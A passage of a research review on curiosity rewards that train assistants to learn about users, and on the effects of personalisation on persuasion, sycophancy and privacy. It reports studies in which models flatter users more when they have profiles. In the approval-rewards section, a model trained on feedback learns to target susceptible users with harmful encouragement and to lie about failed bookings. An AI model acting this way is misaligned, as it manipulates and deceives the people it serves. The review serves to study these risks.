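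*BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) offers a way to measure how much curiosity a task justifies. The value of information is how much it increases the reward an ideal learner could expect. Suppose a health adviser has two plans to choose from, and the right one earns 1 point. A guess earns 0.5 points on average. A question that raises the adviser's belief in the right plan to 0.8 is therefore worth 0.3 points, even without a curiosity bonus. Lidayan and colleagues argue that curiosity rewards are popular because they stand in for this value, which common learning algorithms don't take into account by themselves. The rewards fail when they don't match the value of the information. For example, a television showing static supplies plenty of information of no value. A conversation about learning styles does the same for a user who only wants a sum added up, but an assistant with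 a true drive to know the user's type would start one anyway.

Wan and colleagues' two experiments suggest different answers to whether the added reward is a training aid or a competing drive. In the exercise task, the best policy was to find out the user's type with or without the bonus, because nothing else earned reward. Ordinary training failed to find that policy, and the bonus helped, as a training aid would. In the lessons, the accuracy rewards increased personalisation but lowered quality, as a competing drive would. But a poorly tuned training aid could also lower quality, and the log-accuracy version shows that the trade-off was avoidable.

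There are other reasons to hesitate over the word "curiosity". The reward is a social drive, so it isn't intrinsic by Oudeyer and Kaplan's strict definition, and the grounded versions also depend on a label that the learner never has. The drive is also narrow. The teacher gets no reward for noticing that a student is tired or bored, because the classifier has no category for that. After training there is no reward at all, and the assistant keeps asking questions out of habit, as the artificial fish kept approaching orange shoals. The habit may still be sophisticated. An assistant that has learned to choose the question that best separates the likely types meets part of Amayuelas and colleagues' standard for curiosity, but it loses what it has found out when the conversation ends.

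### Later training methods

Several methods since CURIO also train language models to ask about what people want, mostly without a classifier that scores every turn. *TO-GATE* (2025) trains on conversations in which one model asks questions and another plays the user. The method contrasts good questions with ineffective ones and penalises the ineffective ones, while a second component learns to summarise what the answers revealed. The penalty addresses a weakness of the level reward, which does not penalise a useless question as long as the classifier already classifies the user correctly.

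*Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues, 2025) borrows an idea from image generators, which learn to make pictures by removing noise from spoiled ones. The researchers start with a complete user profile, generate questions that it answers, and then delete the answers one at a time until little of the profile remains. They train the model to reverse this process by learning which question to ask next to restore what is missing. In their tests, this made the model better at asking funnel questions, which start broad and become more specific. The training is grounded in a true profile, and it doesn't need a reward for confidence, which a model could exploit.

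*SpeakRL* (2025), like CURIO, uses reinforcement learning. The model separates its private reasoning about what it is unsure of from the clarifying questions it asks, and it is rewarded for both the timing and the content of those questions. After this training, models completed more tasks and had shorter conversations. Rewarding timing discourages the model from asking when it already has the information it needs, which an accuracy bonus does only weakly.

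*Let Me Clarify* (2026) reviews this line of work and describes another method that rewards useful questions. The method simulates how a conversation would continue after each possible question and scores the question by whether the final answer is correct. It then trains the model to prefer high-scoring questions and to ask only when it needs to. This comes close to rewarding the value of information. A question about the user's learning style would score well only if the answer changed what the assistant said afterwards. The review also notes that clarifying questions are still rare in practice despite this research.

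Such training usually uses simulated users. TO-GATE, whose data was generated by GPT-4, acknowledges that eliciting preferences from real people could be "slightly different". The difference may be larger for a reward like CURIO's, because a real student has no label. Researchers could ask the student for one at the end of the lesson, but by then a controlling assistant might have talked the student into the answer, as it did the classifier. It would be better to have students choose between several pairs of explanations before the lesson, keep the choices hidden, and reward the assistant for how much the conversation helps someone predict them. The assistant can't change choices the student has already made, so it could earn the reward only by finding out what the student had preferred.

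## What happens to users when assistants learn about them

CURIO's teacher learned to classify students that were language models, so nothing it did could harm them. Real people also use assistants that know a good deal about them, and researchers have begun to measure the effects. Their results apply only indirectly to curiosity rewards, because none of the studies below tested a reward for learning about users on real people. In most of the experiments with real users, the assistant had information about the person but earned no reward for getting it. In two other studies, training rewarded the assistant for users' approval rather than for learning about them.

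### Better help

Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, had 992 people discuss their relationships with a language model for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's model received summaries of the earlier conversations, another's received a profile based on a long survey, and the third group's received nothing. Both personalised groups felt that the model's answers suited them better (by 0.67 and 0.79 standard deviations), but they didn't find it more useful or more competent, or feel closer to it. Ratings of usefulness, competence and closeness rose over the five days in all three groups.

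A short summary of past conversations may give an assistant most of the memory it needs. *MemUse* (Sumida, Inoue and Kawahara, 2026) describes a four-month study in which 40 people talked to an AI diary companion. Each session used one of seven kinds of memory, chosen at random. All seven included a summary of past conversations, and six added some or all of the earlier messages. Depending on the kind of memory, the companion scored between 19.7 and 70.1 per cent on standard memory questions, but users' average satisfaction with each kind stayed within 0.06 standard deviations of their satisfaction with the summary alone.

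How an assistant uses its memory may matter more. In 48 sessions, users referred back to an earlier conversation or tested the companion's memory, and they were more satisfied (by 0.56 standard deviations) when the reply picked up the reference. The companion often missed these references. With the full history available, it could answer 78.8 per cent of direct questions about the relevant facts, but it mentioned only 7.9 per cent of those facts in its replies.

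Personalisation has shown clearer benefits in specific tasks. In *Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?* (2025), an assistant adapted to each person's expertise during a timed certification exam. This moderately improved scores and made the work less taxing, although non-experts benefited less from its detailed explanations when they were short of time. In *Deep Personalization* (2026), ten people spent a week with a desktop assistant that watched what they did and offered help unasked. The assistant's score, which penalised both unwanted suggestions and missed opportunities to help, rose from 0.199 to 0.515 out of 1. For example, it learned to help when someone was filling in a "TODO" but to stay quiet when they were scrolling through the document. Of the four assistants described so far, only this one learned from users' feedback, which concerned its suggestions rather than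 how much it had learned about them.

### Persuasion

An assistant that knows its user might also be better at changing the user's mind. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 900 people debated either a human or GPT-4, and some opponents had demographic facts about the participant. In debates where the human and the AI were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 with these facts did better 64.4 per cent of the time (95 per cent confidence interval about 56 to 72 per cent). According to an earlier version of the paper, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), GPT-4 without the facts also did better than humans, but not by a statistically significant amount. This doesn't prove that the facts made the difference, because the gap between a significant result and a non-significant one can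 be small.

A much larger study found that personalisation had only a small effect. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 models try to change the political opinions of 76,977 British adults. Some models had the person's initial opinion and reasons in their prompt. Others had trained on such information along with demographic facts, or used a reward model to pick the reply most likely to persuade that person. This last method did not reward learning about the user. On average, personalisation moved opinions by an extra 0.43 points on a 100-point scale, and no method added more than 1 point. Telling a model to supply facts and evidence added about 2.3 points.

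Tailoring can even make an assistant less persuasive. In *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026), an assistant argued against expert advice on a fictional city's flood barriers. Some of the 407 participants got explanations that drew on their job or hobbies, but a neutral assistant that knew nothing about them was the most persuasive. The tailored assistant told people it was using their background, which may have made them wary. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) reports that personalised appeals for donations raised more than generic ones in one study but not in another, while appeals tailored to the wrong sort of person consistently did worse than generic ones.

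Except for the versions that Hackenburg and colleagues trained, the models in these experiments were given personal information but not trained to use it. They also had only a few facts about each person. These results don't rule out that an assistant with months of private conversations to draw on could be more persuasive.

### Flattery and agreement

There is stronger evidence that knowledge of users makes models more agreeable. Researchers call excessive agreement or flattery "sycophancy". In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) collected two weeks of everyday chatbot conversations from 38 American students, who made 90 queries each on average. They then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts, adapted from Reddit posts whose readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. A reply counted as sycophantic if it didn't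 suggest that the user had done anything wrong. The models answered with no context, with a student's conversations, or with a short memory profile extracted from those conversations using a separate prompt.

| Model | Sycophantic replies, no context | Change with chats (points) | Change with memory profile (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
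| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | Not significant |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |

A student's profile had a much larger effect on three of the models than the chats it came from did, even though it can't contain more information about the student. The profile came with an instruction to personalise, and Jain and colleagues suspect that the instruction mattered more than the information. Llama 4 Scout also became 15 points more sycophantic after long conversations that had nothing to do with the user. GPT 5.1, the newest of the five models, didn't flatter its user more when it had a profile.

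In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of knowing about the user separately from the effect of extra text. They gave 14 models 3,298 messages from invented users, written to invite agreement with a doubtful claim. Putting the user's own profile just before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points. Someone else's profile made little difference, and a long conversation about science and mathematics lowered the rate by 1.45 points. The effect of the user's own profile ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini.

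Even without a profile, the models agreed inappropriately in 34.2 per cent of cases when the user seemed closed to disagreement and 14.0 per cent when the user seemed open to it. In both studies, the models had information about users but were not rewarded for obtaining it.

### Traits that users never stated

An assistant can also work out things that its user hasn't mentioned. Jain and colleagues asked two models to infer the students' political views from their chats, which ranged from coursework to travel plans. Seventy-one per cent of the students said that GPT 4.1 Mini described their views reasonably accurately, and 45 per cent said the same of Claude Sonnet 4. A model that called everyone liberal would also have been right for 45 per cent of the students, since 17 of the 38 called themselves liberal or very liberal.

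The inferences also affected the models' answers to neutral questions. Students rated explanations of government policies by how closely they matched their own views. Access to a student's chats moved a model's explanations towards that student's views by about 0.25 to 0.5 on a four-point scale, but only when the model had correctly inferred the student's politics. Nobody had asked the models to slant their answers or rewarded them for guessing anyone's politics.

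*Beyond PII* (2025) cites research showing that language models can infer age, location, income and sex from what people write. Some users try to remove the clues by hand, but this is tedious and they miss some. A personal assistant that writes on someone's behalf may also reveal private facts to the people who receive its messages. *InferPriv* (2026) describes a test for this: a second model is given only the outgoing message and makes up to three guesses about the sender's private traits. For example, a request to keep every Tuesday afternoon free might suggest a medical condition.

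### Rewards for approval

Developers can also train an assistant on users' reactions. In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 530 people compared four models without knowing which was which. One was a generic model, and another had facts about the person in its prompt. The other two were trained on ratings that people had given two years earlier. One learned from everyone's pooled ratings, and the other also learned from each individual's own. Both were rewarded for gaining people's approval rather than for learning about them.

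| Model | Chosen first | Rating compared with generic model (100-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on individual ratings | 31.8% | +5.78 |
| Trained on pooled ratings | 28.5% | +4.33 |
| Generic | 22.0% | – |
| Facts in the prompt | 17.7% | −3.61 |

Knowing the individual added only about 1.5 points to the gain from training on pooled ratings. The model with facts in its prompt did worst, largely because its answers were shorter. Both trained models were more sycophantic than the others (by 0.5 on a ten-point scale) and behaved more like a friend (by 0.63). People also rated more sycophantic answers higher when length was the same. But in three large sets of human preferences, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that people favoured the more agreeable answer only slightly more often, and often did so when agreement was appropriate.

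In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether rewarding a model for approval can lead it to single out susceptible people. They trained Llama-3-8B on ratings from simulated users, some of whom wanted support for something harmful, such as taking drugs. Most of these users responded well to sound advice, but a few approved if the model encouraged the harmful behaviour. Even when only 2 per cent of users were susceptible, the model learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and encourage them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

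The model got no direct reward for telling users apart, but it had to do so to get the most approval. Adding a reward for accurate knowledge of users, like CURIO's, might make such targeting easier, although nobody in these studies tested the combination. Williams and colleagues also made the task easier than it would be in practice, because their simulated users' traits appeared in the prompt and their ratings followed a script.

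The researchers' remedies worked only partly. Mixing safety data into the training had little effect, even when it made up three quarters of the total. Filtering out harmful conversations helped in some settings, but in a travel-booking task the model stopped lying about failed bookings and started talking users out of their trips. Standard tests for sycophancy often showed no change, probably because the model behaved badly only with certain users.

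### What deployed assistants remember

According to Kirk and colleagues, most deployed assistants personalise their answers by adding text about the user to the prompt. This makes them more like the assistants that had information than like CURIO. Yazan and colleagues note that ChatGPT and Claude let people enter details such as occupation, interests and values, and also store memories from conversations. Gemini has a similar feature called "personal context", and Akbulut and colleagues say AI agents may draw on data from other companies' apps. Jain and colleagues report that Gemini can use a person's entire web search history, while the Meta AI app uses their activity on Facebook and Instagram.

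ChatGPT users can disable its memory, or use Temporary Chat for conversations they want to keep separate, but some don't know about these controls. In a study of 20 ChatGPT users described in *Biased or Personalized?* (2026), 15 knew that information could carry over between conversations, and 12 knew about features such as Memory or Temporary Chat. One participant planned to start using these controls after learning about them in the study.

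### When an assistant knows too little

Turning off personalisation altogether could do harm, most obviously in health advice. Ibuprofen, for example, is a reasonable suggestion for most people with a headache but a risky one for somebody with kidney disease. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) compares two safety ratings of real conversations from four countries, one without information about the user and one with a profile of the user's lasting health conditions. About a quarter of the conversations rated low-risk without the profile were rated high-risk with it. Only 5.6 to 9.9 per cent of those rated high-risk without the profile were rated low-risk with it.

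*Safe for Whom?* (2025) gives two examples of advice that scored 5 out of 7 for safety for a generic user but 2 or 3 for a vulnerable one. These comparisons show what an assistant can miss, but not that it would have given safer advice if it had been given the user's profile. The diary companion, for example, often failed to use facts it had.

### Safeguards

One proposal is for assistants to ask users about themselves openly instead of inferring things about them. In Kirk and colleagues' survey, users preferred this approach. Methods that relied on what people chose to tell a system scored 74.2 out of 100 for acceptability, while methods that inferred things from sources such as chat history or psychological traits scored 52.5. However, the open methods included users' ratings of responses, and the models trained on those ratings were more sycophantic. Asking openly gives users more say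 over what an assistant knows but doesn't ensure that it will be honest with them.

A designer could also limit the traits that a reward covers. CURIO's teacher, for example, earned its bonus only for identifying a learning style. This removes an incentive to pry, but the models in Jain and colleagues' study could infer political views without that incentive, so limits on how an assistant uses what it knows may matter as much. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest withholding or rewriting a profile when a task calls for correcting the user. In their experiment, putting a long, unrelated conversation between the profile and the message reduced the rise in inappropriate agreement from 6.97 points to 2.42. This suggests that a profile's placement matters, but it doesn't test their proposal directly. Participants in *Biased or Personalized?* tended to prefer memory confined to one project over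 memory about them personally.

Another safeguard is to stop collecting information when more of it would no longer help. *VISTA* (2026) does this for a system that asks survey questions to learn a user's values. It chooses each question by how much the answer should help predict the user's responses to a particular set of other questions. If Gₜ is the expected information from the best remaining question after t answers, the system stops when

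Gₜ < εG₀,

where ε is a fraction set by the designer. With ε = 0.1 and a first question worth 0.40 bits, it stops when no remaining question is worth more than 0.04 bits. But the threshold depends on the first question, so if that one was nearly useless, the system may go on to ask others that are just as useless. *When to Ask a Question* (2026) includes the user's effort directly, in a model where users benefit from an accurate result but lose something with every question they have to answer. The diary study supports having some such limit, since extra memory beyond a summary didn't make users more satisfied.

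People can also correct or delete what an assistant knows. In *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026), 34 people tried assistants that offered help unprompted, and they valued ones that learned in a stable and correctable way. Few people may bother to delete anything, though. Jain and colleagues let students remove any query from the study, and only six did, removing 14 of roughly 3,400 queries. Deletion is also harder once information has shaped a model's training. Kirk and colleagues' individual model stored a small set of numbers for each person, but these were trained together with the rest of the network, so deleting one person's numbers wouldn't undo all the effects of that person's ratings.

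Consent is difficult when people don't know what an assistant can infer. Someone who agrees to share their search history hasn't necessarily agreed to have a model guess their politics from it. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) points out that earlier research had shown that models can make such inferences but had not established when users would accept their use. Akbulut and colleagues recommend letting people easily see and remove what they have shared, because they may change their minds. An assistant could likewise show users what it has inferred and ask permission before acting on it.
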